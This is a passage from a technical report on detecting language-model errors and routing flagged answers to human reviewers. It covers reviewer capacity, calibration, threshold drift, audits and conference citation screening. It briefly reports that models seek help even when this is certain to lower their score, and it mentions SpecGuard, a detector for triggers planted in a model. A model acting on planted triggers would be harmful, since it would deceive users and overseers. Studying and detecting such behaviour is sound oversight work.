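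In their news test, a small model wrote summaries of up to 20 tokens and a larger version of it served as the expert. They measured how much each method reduced the loss, averaged over all amounts of deferral, compared with deferring at random. Handing over whole summaries was no better than random, with gains of at most 0.4%. Token-level deferral gained 7.6% with a trained selector and 5.5% with a simple threshold on token probability, out of a possible 15.5%. One-time deferral gained 2.4%, which is within the variation between runs. One-time deferral did better at planning routes between 50 cities, where it gained 11.5%, compared with 6.2% for the best method that handed over whole routes.

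Rayan and Tewari used programs as the experts and scored summaries by word overlap with a reference, not by factual accuracy. A person can't sensibly supply one token at a time, so the natural unit for a reviewer is a claim or a flagged span, which they leave to later work.

### When reviewers can read only 500 cases

Suppose a service gives 10,000 answers a day and 5% of them are wrong. A detector with a recall of 72% and a false positive rate of 10% flags 360 of the 500 wrong answers and 950 of the 9,500 correct ones. Reviewers would receive 1,310 cases a day, of which 27% are real errors. The 140 wrong answers that the detector misses would still reach users.

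If the reviewers can read only 500 cases, 810 are left over each day. Holding them for later doesn't work, because after five days the backlog is 4,050 cases, or more than eight days of reading. The operator has to decide which cases the reviewers read and what to do with the rest.

If reviewers read 500 flagged cases in arbitrary order, those cases would include about 137 errors. Under the normal model from the section on AUROC, the 500 with the highest scores would include about 240. The operator can select these by raising the threshold until the system flags about 500 answers a day, which gives a recall of about 48% and an FPR of just under 3%. If reviewers correct every error they read and the system releases everything else, 260 wrong answers reach users each day, compared with 363 when the reading order is arbitrary. If the operator instead keeps the lower threshold and withholds the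 810 flagged answers that reviewers don't read, only 140 wrong answers get through, but users lose about 690 correct ones.

Small differences in how a detector ranks cases can greatly change how many of them people must review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without review differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. At 10,000 cases a day, that is a difference of 960 reviews.

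Scores alone still don't measure how well the reviewer would do on a case. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that a reviewer who can take 5% of cases should get the 5% where the reviewer's advantage over the model, *p* − *q*, is largest. Suppose the colleague has room for one more case. The colleague's advantage is 18 points on the judgment date but only 10 on another date, which the model gets wrong half the time and the colleague 40% of the time. The colleague should take the judgment date, even though the model is much less certain about the other one.

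The advantage of the last case that fits within the reviewer's capacity sets the threshold for deferral. If it is 30 points, a case with an advantage of 25 stays with the model. Wu and colleagues find this threshold while the system runs. They keep a counter that rises whenever the reviewer gets a case and falls slowly otherwise, and they subtract half of it from the reviewer's estimated accuracy to get the reviewer's score. If the reviewer can take 5% of cases, one deferral adds 0.95 to the counter, so the score drops by 0.475 and takes 19 cases without a deferral to recover.

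Their method made fewer errors than random assignment at every workload they tried, including in a test that paired a human annotator with an image classifier. Random assignment is a weak baseline, however. The main experiments don't compare the method with deferring the most uncertain cases, so they don't show how much an operator gains by also modelling the reviewer. On one dataset, collecting 100 cases before assigning any of them reduced errors a little further but delayed the assignments.

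### Putting a stronger model in between

A stronger model can reduce the number of cases that people need to review. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a chain of a small model, a large model and a person. The system estimates the probability that each answer is correct and the uncertainty of that estimate, using 100 labelled examples for calibration. It shows the small model's answer if the probability is high enough and the uncertainty low enough. If only the probability is too low, the large model answers instead. If the uncertainty is too high at either stage, the case goes to the person.

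The thresholds aim to minimise

$$R = P(\text{error and no deferral}) + \lambda_c\,E[\text{computing cost}] + \lambda_a\,P(\text{deferral})$$

The first term is the joint risk of the two models, and the λs weight the costs of computing and of a person's time. On science and medical questions, the chain was usually more accurate than a single model, at lower cost.

The design has two weaknesses. Its formula gives every deferral the same penalty, λₐ, so it leaves out the reviewer's mistakes. The design also sets no minimum probability that the large model's answer is correct, so the system can show the user an answer it has confidently rated as probably wrong, even though a person might do better.

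A stronger model can also check the flags. Suppose it recognises 80% of the 360 flagged errors and wrongly confirms 20% of the 950 false alarms. Reviewers then receive 288 errors and 190 correct answers, or 478 cases, which is within their capacity. That is better than the 240 errors they would find by reading the highest-scoring cases, but it requires 1,310 extra checks a day and a second model that hasn't learned the same falsehoods as the first. The scoring method matters too, because the length bias described earlier can make the system escalate answers merely because they are long.

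### A threshold that rises with the queue

A fixed threshold sends reviewers the same share of cases whether they are idle or a day behind. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) accounts for waiting by assigning a penalty to each wrong answer the system shows, each review, and each period a case spends in the queue. The best policy defers a case only when the expected penalty for an error exceeds the full penalty for adding the case to the queue, including the delay it causes to other cases.

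In their main experiments, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per period for each waiting case. One question arrives per period, and the experts finish a case in 35% of periods. If reviews were instant, the system should defer any answer with more than a 25% chance of error. With these delays, their formulas raise that threshold at the end of the run to about 31% when the queue is empty, 65% when four cases are waiting and 91% when seven are. Earlier in the run, the thresholds are at least as high, because a new case also delays later ones.

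The system also has to learn how reliable the model is, but it gets the right answer only for cases that it defers. If early luck makes one kind of answer look more reliable than it is, the system stops deferring those cases and no longer gets the answers that would correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious lower estimate of the model's accuracy, which rises as reviews come in, so the system defers more at first.

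They tested the method on mathematics and medical questions, measuring confidence by how many of 20 sampled answers agreed. On the mathematics questions, agreement was informative, and a policy that took it at face value did about as well as the basic version of their method. On the medical questions, agreement was nearly useless because accuracy barely changed until all 20 answers matched, and even then was only 79% for the larger model and 68% for the smaller one. Taking agreement at face value on these questions led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of their method.

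All of these were simulations in which the expert was always right. Real reviewers under pressure make mistakes, so a long queue probably does more harm than the holding cost implies.

### Tired reviewers

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, 2026) cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases early in the morning but only 71.7% by late morning. They also picked out nine people who passed the attention checks in a simple image-labelling task but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of a session.

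Their system estimates the reviewer's current reliability from the time and from recent results, and keeps more cases for the model when the reviewer is doing badly. In simulations of three of the image labellers, standard deferral, which assumes the person's reliability is constant, was right on 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% of images, while the new method was right on 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8%. The gains were similar when they replayed the labellers' real answers, though the smallest could have been due to chance.

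Most of the gain came from knowing when people tire, since the method kept between 89% and 98% of its advantage without using any of the reviewer's results. An operator may get much of the benefit by sending fewer cases late in a shift. Recent results matter more when a reviewer has an unusually bad day. In another test, on chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gains there are little guide to those in a normal hospital.

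### Convincing drafts and missing ones

Reviewers who see the model's answer tend to accept it. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 US clinicians to read patient cases and decide whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, for heart failure and for chronic lung disease. For the conditions analysed, where the AI's prediction was usually wrong, clinicians made the right decision 62% of the time without AI but 50% when they saw its predictions.

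Another group saw the message "the model defers to you" instead of the prediction. Their accuracy partly recovered, but they left conditions untreated more often than clinicians did without AI, especially if they had never used AI at work. Many simulations of deferral assume that people decide deferred cases as they would without a model. This experiment contradicts that assumption, so an operator should measure *q* in the actual workflow. The researchers also used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, and only about 11% of the hidden ones were correct. A real detector would hide many more correct predictions.

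People easily miss plausible errors in longer work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks. They were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

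Those physicians had no flags. Marking the doubtful sentence should help, but the earlier evidence on highlights suggests that it may also draw attention away from unmarked errors.

### When most alerts are false

In the queue of 1,310 cases, 73% of flags are false alarms, and the share would be higher if errors were rarer. A reviewer who has just cleared a dozen correct answers may pay less attention to the next one.

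Research on people who watch for rare signals supports this concern. Their detection gets worse as the signal becomes rarer and the watch longer, according to the summary of that research in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) concludes that checking a very accurate model can cost more than checking a mediocre one, because inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI improves.

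Neither work measured people checking flagged text, so the size of the effect there is unknown. The effect is still another reason for an operator to raise the threshold when review capacity is short. Reviewers find an error in nearly half of the 500 highest-scoring cases, compared with about a quarter of cases at the lower threshold.

### The error rate of the whole system

If reviewers answer the flagged questions afresh, the system's error rate is the share of errors that the detector missed plus the reviewers' errors on the flagged cases:

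$$\pi(1-r) + q \times \text{flag rate}$$

In the example with 10,000 answers, 140 + 1,310*q wrong answers a day remain after review, where q is the share of flagged cases that reviewers get wrong. If q is 10%, 271 errors remain, compared with 500 without review. The break-even point is the flag's precision, the 27% of flagged cases that the model gets wrong. Reviewers with a higher error rate than that add errors.

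More often, reviewers correct a draft. As with a search, they fix some of the flagged wrong answers and spoil some of the flagged correct ones. The number of errors left is the original 500, minus those fixed, plus those introduced.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food-aid payments, shows that the reviewers' correction rate matters as much as the AI's detection rate. In its main setting, the AI flags 80% of detectable errors and reviewers correct 80% of those, so 64% get fixed. Lowering either rate to 60% reduces this to 48%. Whichever rate is lowered, reviewing only the flagged payments brings 17 jurisdictions to the target error rate.

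The table shows how many errors are left among the 10,000 answers. The careful reviewer repairs 80% of the errors and spoils 2% of the correct answers. The weak reviewer also spoils 2% but repairs only 30%, roughly the rate at which the physicians caught planted errors. The system releases every answer that nobody reads.

| Cases read each day | Wrong answers left, perfect reviewer | Careful reviewer | Weak reviewer |
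|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,310 flagged | 140 | 231 | 411 |
| The 500 with the highest scores | 260 | 313 | 433 |
| 500 flagged cases in arbitrary order | 363 | 398 | 466 |

Reviewers could cover all 1,310 cases by spending less time on each. If that lowers the repair rate from 80% to below about 57%, more errors will remain than if they had read only the top 500 carefully.

Weak reviewers can also introduce more errors than they fix. At a repair rate of 30%, reviewers who read all the flagged cases remove 108 errors. If they spoiled more than about 11% of the correct answers instead of 2%, the number of errors would rise.

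An operator can estimate both rates by adding test drafts to the normal queue, some known to be correct and some known to be wrong. The wrong drafts should be real model errors that the detector flagged, because reviewers may find invented errors easier or harder to spot. Reviewers shouldn't be able to tell which drafts are tests, or they will read those more carefully.

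## How should thresholds be set, and do they hold after launch?

An operator should set each threshold at the error probability above which the next action has a lower expected loss than the current one. These thresholds often become wrong after launch. A reworded prompt, an unannounced change to a hosted model or a new group of users can at least double a detector's false-positive rate.

### Comparing the cost of each action

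Chow's rule compares answering with refusing, and the same comparison works for four actions. Let *p* be the probability that the draft answer is wrong, and suppose that a wrong answer costs 100 and a refusal 20, in any unit. A human review costs 15 in all: 10 for the reviewer's time and the user's wait, and 5 because the reviewer gets 5% of cases wrong. A search costs 1, repairs 60% of wrong drafts and spoils 2% of correct ones, so its expected cost is

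$$1 + 100\,\big[0.40\,p + 0.02\,(1-p)\big] = 3 + 38p$$

| Chance of error | Answer (100*p*) | Search (3 + 38*p*) | Review | Refuse | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 3.8 | 15 | 20 | Answer |
| 16% | 16 | 9.1 | 15 | 20 | Search |
| 40% | 40 | 18.2 | 15 | 20 | Review |
| 60% | 60 | 25.8 | 15 | 20 | Review |

Searching has a lower expected loss than answering once *p*, the chance of error, passes 3/62 (about 0.05), and review has a lower expected loss than searching once *p* reaches 12/38 (about 0.32). If the review queue is full, the system should search when *p* is between 3/62 and 17/38 (about 0.45) and refuse above that. The lawyer's flagged date has a 16% chance of error, so the system should search.

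The review cost is the same in every row only because this reviewer is equally good at easy and hard cases. *Learning to defer* methods, described earlier, drop that assumption. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) calculates the value of asking an expert similarly, as the expert's accuracy minus a fee and a penalty for waiting. As its title suggests, models ask for help even when this is certain to lower their score. That is a reason to have the surrounding system make the comparison rather than the model.

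The thresholds also determine how much work each action creates. The next table shows what happens to 1,000 answers, assuming a detector with an AUROC of 0.90, a base rate of 5% and the normal model from the section on AUROC.

| Available actions | Shown unchanged | Searched | Reviewed | Refused | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Answer or refuse | 937 | 0 | 0 | 63 | 3.66 |
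| Answer, search or refuse | 781 | 198 | 0 | 21 | 2.95 |
| All four | 781 | 183 | 36 | 0 | 2.81 |

Adding search to a system that could only answer or refuse lowers the average cost by about a fifth. Adding reviewers as well lowers it only slightly more, because just 36 answers in 1,000 are doubtful enough to need review.

Poor sources change the best policy. If search repaired 32% of wrong answers and spoiled 24% of right ones, as it did for the 8B model on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, a search would cost 25 + 44*p*. That is more than a refusal costs at any *p*, so the system should never search. It should instead send answers with more than a 15% chance of error to review, and reviewers would receive 85 answers per 1,000 instead of 36.

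The costs are usually guesses. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) sets the cost of a correctly routed support ticket at 0, human triage at 1 and a misrouted ticket at 5, so a ticket should go to a person when the chance of error exceeds 20%. It states that these values are illustrative and that every conclusion about deployment depends on them. An operator can still check which thresholds are sensitive to the guess. In the example above, if an error costs 50 instead of 100, searching starts at 6% and review at 55%. If it costs 200, they start at 4% and 20%. The search threshold barely changes, so the operator should focus on estimating the costs that govern review.

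### From raw scores to probabilities

All of these thresholds apply to probabilities, but most detectors produce scores. Suppose entities that the probe scores at about 0.82, as it did the token "04", are wrong 16% of the time. A system that treated 0.82 as a probability would send the date to a colleague, although a search is the better choice at a 16% risk of error. A probe trained on text in which half the entities were wrong, for example, will give scores that are too high for text in which one in forty is wrong.

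To correct this, a developer takes labelled examples, compares their scores with how often they were wrong, and fits a map from one to the other. Four maps are common:

- Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, *p* = σ(*az* + *b*), where *z* is the raw score, often on the log-odds scale.
- Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs by a single number, which makes all its probabilities more or less extreme.
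- Histogram binning sorts the examples into groups of equal size by score and gives each group its measured error rate.
- Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting staircase that never goes down. If four equal groups, from the lowest scores to the highest, contain 2%, 6%, 4% and 20% errors, it merges the middle two and assigns both 5%.

The corrections can be large. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), the median confidence for one group of decisions was 0.999. The Platt curve for that group, with a slope of 0.25 and an intercept of −0.45 on the log-odds scale, lowers that confidence to 0.78. Without the correction, the system would have shown such an answer when, at the costs above, it should have searched.

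Temperature scaling is the weakest choice for error flags because it can pull a yes-or-no confidence towards one half but never past it. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found small models that stated near-certainty but were right about as often as chance. For one of them, Gemma3-1B on science questions, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.262 and Platt scaling to 0.030. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) also reports that temperature scaling was generally ineffective. It has done better on other tasks, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites work by Guo and colleagues in which it matched or beat more complex methods on many classifiers.

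The other three maps perform about equally well. In the code-revision experiments, replacing Platt scaling with either alternative changed the calibration error by 0.01 to 0.03. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) used these maps to correct Llama-3.1-8B's estimate of its own correctness on hard arithmetic problems. Isotonic regression removed 40% of the error, and Platt scaling removed 39%.

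In *Provable Limits*, isotonic regression reduced the number of distinct confidence levels from an average of 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases to one. With only one level, every answer gets the same action. Platt scaling kept all the levels, so it is the better default when labels are scarce.

Scarce labels limit every method. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model* requires at least ten examples per histogram group, but one error in ten examples is compatible with a true error rate of about 0.3% to 45%. That range includes both the search and the review thresholds. Five errors in 100 examples still leave a range of 1.6% to 11%. Labeled examples therefore need to be most plentiful around the scores where the action changes.

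Good calibration alone doesn't make a detector useful. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, point out that an estimator that gives every answer the base rate is perfectly calibrated. With a 5% base rate and the costs above, that estimator would make the system search for every answer, at an average cost of 4.90, compared with 2.81 for the detector with an AUROC of 0.90. Conversely, an estimator that gives 75% confidence to every correct answer and 25% to every wrong one is badly calibrated, but any threshold between those values separates correct answers from wrong ones perfectly.

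They therefore propose a score for the decisions themselves, which is 1 for an estimator that always accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones, and 0 for one that does the reverse. For six models that call software tools, rescaling the models' own probabilities with a histogram gave a calibration error of 0.02 and a decision score of 0.78, averaged over all thresholds. A classifier that used late-layer activations had a worse calibration error, 0.07, but a better decision score, 0.87. On summaries of scientific papers, the two methods had the same decision score. A developer comparing detectors should calculate the loss from the resulting actions on held-out examples, and treat calibration as an intermediate step.

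### HaluGate, a pipeline that checks its own flags

HaluGate combines these parts in software that operators can install. vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, published it in December 2025. HaluGate checks whether an answer agrees with the data the model received from a tool, such as a database lookup. In vLLM's example, the tool returns 1887–1889 as the Eiffel Tower's construction dates and 330 metres as its height, but the model tells the user that it was built in 1950 and is 500 metres tall.

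A small classifier first checks whether the user's prompt calls for facts. Requests for poems, opinions or help with code skip the remaining steps, which saves time and avoids false flags on fiction. The classifier takes about 12 milliseconds and correctly classified 96.4% of its validation prompts.

For factual prompts, a second classifier reads the tool's output, the question and the finished answer, and labels each token of the answer as supported or not. It flags tokens that score above 0.8 and joins neighbouring ones into spans, in this example "1950" and "500 meters". On its own, this classifier has an F1 of 59%. According to vLLM, it misses nearly half of the hallucinations, and a third of its flags are false.

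A third model then compares each flagged span with the tool's output. HaluGate drops the flag if the output supports the span, gives it a severity of 4 if the output contradicts the span, and gives it a severity of 2 if the output does neither. This step can remove false flags but can't find errors that the token classifier missed, so the pipeline still misses nearly half of all errors. vLLM gives no accuracy figure for the stages combined.

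The operator chooses one of four responses:

- Put the warning in the response's header, which other programs can read but the user normally doesn't see.
- Insert a warning into the text.
- Block the answer and return an error.
- Only log the flag.

The header option leaves the response to the operator's own software, which can, for instance, block contradictions and send unsupported claims to reviewers. If about two thirds of flags are right, a flagged claim's chance of being wrong is well above the 32% threshold in the cost example, so review would be better than a warning. But that precision comes from vLLM's test data and would be lower where errors are rarer.

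vLLM puts the added delay at 76 to 162 milliseconds. The first figure is the sum of the median times for each step and the second the sum of their 99th percentiles. Both assume short tool outputs. By vLLM's own account, the token classifier alone takes about 125 milliseconds for 4,000 tokens of context and 365 for 16,000.

HaluGate cannot check an answer the model gives from memory. If the lawyer's chatbot has no tool for looking up court records, the false "2004" passes, and HaluGate can only label the answer as factual but unverified. Its default thresholds (0.6 for the prompt, 0.8 for tokens and 0.9 for the final comparison) are raw scores, so an operator has to fit them to its own labelled traffic and costs.

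### When the flagged text is already on screen

A header is sent before the text, so a system that reports flags there has to finish and check an answer before showing any of it. If an answer takes 20 seconds to write, most users would rather watch it appear, but then a flag may come too late. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes streaming as a sequence of release decisions that can't be undone, so a monitor that eventually detects a problem can still fail because it has already released the chunk that completed it.

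Holding back one sentence solves most of this with little added delay. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write the next sentence while a separate classifier checks the current one, and the user sees only checked text. In the paper's timing test, the average answer had 16 chunks of about ten tokens, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Stopping the model for every check would add 576 milliseconds. Running the checks while the model wrote added only 36 milliseconds, as long as the model wrote no more than 160 tokens per second. At 320 tokens per second, the checks fell slightly behind and the delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds. The first words also appear one chunk later, or about a quarter of a second at 40 tokens per second.

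SentGuard detects harmful content, not false statements, but the timing would be similar for a fact-checking classifier of the same size. In one test, a version trained only on complete answers caught 61% of the harmful ones within two sentences, while a version also trained on partial answers caught 89%. This result probably applies to fact-checking too, so a developer who plans to check unfinished text should train and calibrate on unfinished text.

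A probe needs a shorter buffer. The detector in *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) crossed its threshold within an average of 1.2 tokens after a factual error began, so holding back four or five tokens would usually be enough to catch a false date before the user sees it. Stopping on a flag would also interrupt some correct text, since about 28% of the tokens the detector flagged as part of false entities were correct. The paper advises operators who stop on a flag to track false interruptions and the cost of restarting.

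Commercial content filters can check text before the user sees it or while it is being shown. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, Amazon's Bedrock service by default buffers and scans each part of a response before showing it, which is slower but more accurate. Microsoft earlier announced an option for its Azure OpenAI service that returns text immediately and filters it in parallel, which is faster but may show users text that the filter then rejects.

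Once a false statement is visible, the system can retract or annotate it. The system in *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (2026) holds back the first 64 characters of a translation, shows them if they pass a check, and checks the full text at the end. If that second check fails, it removes the translation and replaces it. This suits a translation that is wrong as a whole, but replacing a 500-word answer because of one doubtful date would make the lawyer read it twice.

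The best option depends mainly on how long the check takes. A sentence buffer can hide the 36 milliseconds a classifier needs, and perhaps a fast search, but not the afternoon a colleague might take to reply. A deferred claim therefore has to be marked "being checked" or left out until the colleague replies. When the system corrects visible text, it should show what it changed, since the lawyer may already have copied the old date, and withdraw any later sentence that relied on that date. If another program acts on the text, for example by sending an email, the system has to wait for the check, because a later correction can't undo the action.

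### What moves an operating point

A detector's recall and FPR depend on the text and settings it is used with. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark for tools that detect invented citations, provides the clearest measurements of how both rates change. The next section describes it in full. Most of the tools are language models that read a reference and judge whether it is real. The table shows the share of real citations that the tools wrongly flagged before and after a single change.

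| Change | Model acting as detector | FPR before | FPR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter instructions | GPT-5.1 | 58.0% | 21.2% |
| Instructions that encourage "uncertain" | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.1% | 1.5% |
| Same model name, four months later | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| Papers from 2024–25 instead of 2021–23 | GPT-5.1 | 41.1% | 75.9% |
| Papers from 2024–25 instead of 2021–23 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0% | 59.5% |
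| Papers from 2024–25 instead of 2021–23 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.2% | 7.3% |
| Biomedicine instead of machine learning | GPT-5.1 | 41.1% | 10.5% |
| Biomedicine instead of machine learning | Qwen3-235B | 53.3% | 97.4% |

Rewording the prompt changed the false positive rate (FPR) by 10 to 37 percentage points in three of the four models that Kim and colleagues tested. The FPR of the fourth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, changed by only 4.3 points, which is within the noise for a sample with 69 real citations. Recall fell along with the FPR, so changing the wording acts much like changing a threshold. GPT-5.1 caught 91% of the invented citations with the original prompt and 72% with a short one. The order of the models hardly changed, so a published comparison can help an operator choose a model but not predict its FPR under a different prompt.

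The change in Claude Opus 4.7 is more worrying because the operator does nothing to cause it. Kim and colleagues used the same prompts and settings with the same model name on May 5 and September 2, 2026. The FPR more than doubled, and recall rose from 75.2% to 90.6%. Under the normal model, the distance between the two score curves grew only from about 2.1 to 2.3, so most of the change was a shift towards flagging more. Some operators would welcome the extra recall, but reviewers who had planned for 72 false alarms per 1,000 real citations would receive 154.

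The text a model has to judge also changes over time. Kim and colleagues found that most models treated papers published after their training data ended as suspicious. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 held steady on papers from 2024 and 2025, but all eleven models tested wrongly flagged at least 94% of biomedical papers dated 2026. In 89% of those false alarms, the model cited the date as its reason. Reminding models of their cutoff and telling them to answer "uncertain" when in doubt had mixed results. Sonnet 4.6 then sensibly declined to judge more of the recent citations (49%) than the older ones (9%), while GPT-5.1 declined 94% of the recent ones and 53% of the older ones. A probe that has learned to distrust unfamiliar names could become less reliable in the same way, though Kim and colleagues didn't test probes.

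A new group of users can move the FPR in either direction, as the biomedical rows show. Those rows compare papers from the same years, so recency doesn't explain the difference. In some cases only the threshold needs to change. *SpecGuard* (2026), which detects hidden triggers planted in a model, found that the scores of normal text differed between chat, mathematics, code and summaries but stayed clearly apart from those of triggered text. It recommends setting the threshold on representative traffic instead of training a new detector. In other cases the detector's ranking fails, which no threshold can fix. *PARALLAX* (2026) trained the *DRIFT* detector on one benchmark and got an AUROC of 0.725 on another built in a similar way, but the AUROC fell sharply on test sets built differently.

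Even if recall and FPR stay the same, a new base rate changes what a score means. The odds of error for every answer rise or fall by the same factor as the overall odds:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

If the share of wrong answers doubles from 5% to 10%, the odds of error rise by a factor of 2.1. An answer with a 2.4% chance of error under the old calibration now has a 5% chance, and one with an 18% chance now has a 32% chance. The system should therefore start searching and deferring at about half the previous thresholds on the old scale. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested thresholds without such a correction on three sets of questions put to small models, where the share of hallucinated answers ranged from 2.5% to 93%. Thresholds tuned where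 errors were common had an F1 of 0.06 where errors were rare, while flagging every answer would have scored about 0.05.

An operator can catch many of these changes by rerunning a fixed set of labelled examples after every change to the prompt, the model or its settings. For a hosted model, it should also run the set on a schedule, because the provider may change the model without changing its name. A rise in FPR from 7% to 15% is about four times the sampling error with 500 correct examples, but less than twice the sampling error with 100, so in the smaller set it could be due to chance. After an update to the model that writes the answers, the operator should also retest any probe that reads its activations and recalibrate any conformal threshold, for the reasons given earlier.

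Tracking the flag rate on live traffic gives a quicker warning because it requires no labels. If 5% of citations were invented, Opus 4.7's change would have raised the share it flagged from 10.6% to 19.2%. A jump like that shows that something changed, but someone has to check a sample to find out whether errors or false alarms increased.

An operator may not be able to move the threshold back. Kim and colleagues found that most of these models output only a few distinct confidence values. For seven of eight tools, choosing the best threshold improved F1 by less than 0.35 points over the default. If the detector is a language model, the operator may have to rewrite its prompt or replace the model to restore the old operating point.

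### Auditing answers that have no flag

Reviewers see the flagged answers, so they soon learn how many flags are false. Errors that the detector missed go unnoticed unless the operator looks for them. The most direct way to find them is to have someone check a random sample of unflagged answers against reliable sources.

Suppose an auditor checks 500 unflagged answers and finds 5 errors. The measured error rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval (by the Clopper–Pearson method used earlier) runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. In the earlier example, 8,690 of the service's 10,000 daily answers had no flag, so this interval implies between 28 and about 200 missed errors a day. If reviewers find 360 errors among the flagged answers, the detector's recall could be between 64% and 93%.

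Larger samples narrow the range slowly. Finding 50 errors in 5,000 answers gives an interval of about 0.7% to 1.3%. Detecting a change is harder still. For an 80% chance of noticing that the rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, the operator needs about 2,300 answers from before the change and as many from after it. An audit of 500 answers can reveal that a detector has stopped working, but it can't confirm that the detector is as good as it was last month. Even if the audit finds no errors, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%.

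Sampling more heavily where errors are likely makes better use of the auditor's time if the operator weights the results. Suppose 1,000 of the 8,690 unflagged answers scored just below the threshold. The auditor checks 250 of them and finds 10 errors, then checks 250 of the other 7,690 and finds 1. Scaling each sample up to its full group gives about 40 errors in the first group and 31 in the second, or 0.8% of all unflagged answers. Dividing 11 by 500 would give 2.2%, almost three times too high. The auditor can't skip the lower-scoring group, because it contains the confident errors, which are nearly half of the estimated total in this example.

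At rates this low, the auditor's mistakes matter. An auditor who wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers will report about 5 errors in 500 even if there are none. An automatic labeller like the one Obeso and colleagues used makes far more of these mistakes, so it couldn't do this job alone. A second person should confirm each reported error, which is little extra work when there are only a few. Missed errors are harder to correct for. If the auditor overlooks one in five, the true count is about 25% higher than the reported one. Test items like those suggested for reviewers can show what share of errors the auditor misses.

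User complaints can't replace the random sample because, like thumbs-up ratings, they miss the errors that users don't notice. The reviewers' decisions can't replace it either, because they cover only flagged answers. But the sample and the reviews together cover the whole range of scores, so the operator can use them to refit the map from scores to probabilities. For this, the operator needs to store the original draft and its score for every answer, including answers that were rewritten after a search. Otherwise the labels would apply to the corrected text, and the new map would understate the need for the detector's flags.

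## What has happened where flags were put to work?

Organisations have used error flags to screen conference papers, watch hospital patients, sort mammograms and hand customer-service chats to people. In the cases below, the flags came from a later check against records, a second look at a draft or proposed action, or a risk score computed on other data, and never from a language model's token probabilities or a probe. The cases therefore test the arithmetic and decision rules of the earlier sections more than the detectors.

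### Invented references at conferences

References are easier to check than most claims, because the cited work either exists or doesn't. ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026 and screened them for references to non-existent works. Software checked the finished text by extracting each reference and looking for it in several bibliographic databases and on the web.

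According to the organisers, the software had a significant false-positive rate. For instance, it flagged real papers whose foreign-language titles the authors had translated into English. Area chairs, who each oversee a group of submissions, therefore checked the flagged references, and the program chairs then checked them all again. At least three people looked at every flagged paper. The conference rejected papers confirmed to contain invented references without further review, and authors could appeal.

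ICLR did not publish the false-positive rate or a separate count of submissions rejected for invented references. It rejected 779 submissions (4%) for violations of all kinds, so that count is at most 779.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) checked citations later still, after receiving the final versions of accepted papers. ACL reports that an automated system flagged possible problems, and that senior organisers reviewed every flagged citation and found over 100 papers citing non-existent literature. The conference withdrew its acceptance of those papers. The organisers acknowledge that some authors may already have booked travel. In a later update, they sent the papers back through the normal resubmission process.

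Penalties have since grown. GPTZero, which sells detection software, describes an arrangement with the conference EMNLP 2026 to check every reference in every submission. Senior committee members verify the flags, and a single unverifiable reference can get a paper rejected and bar all its authors from that year's conference and the next. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports a similar step by the preprint server arXiv, which bans authors for one year where there is "incontrovertible evidence" of such errors.

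The only evidence for the commercial tool's accuracy is a claim by its vendor, GPTZero, of more than 99% (Fortune, 2026). If invented citations are rare, software that never flagged anything could reach the same figure. GPTZero also scanned 300 ICLR submissions and lists 50 invented citations that it confirmed, each from a different paper. If those 300 were typical, about 3,300 ICLR submissions in all would contain one. The company expected to find hundreds, so the sample was probably not random.

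### How rare is an invented reference?

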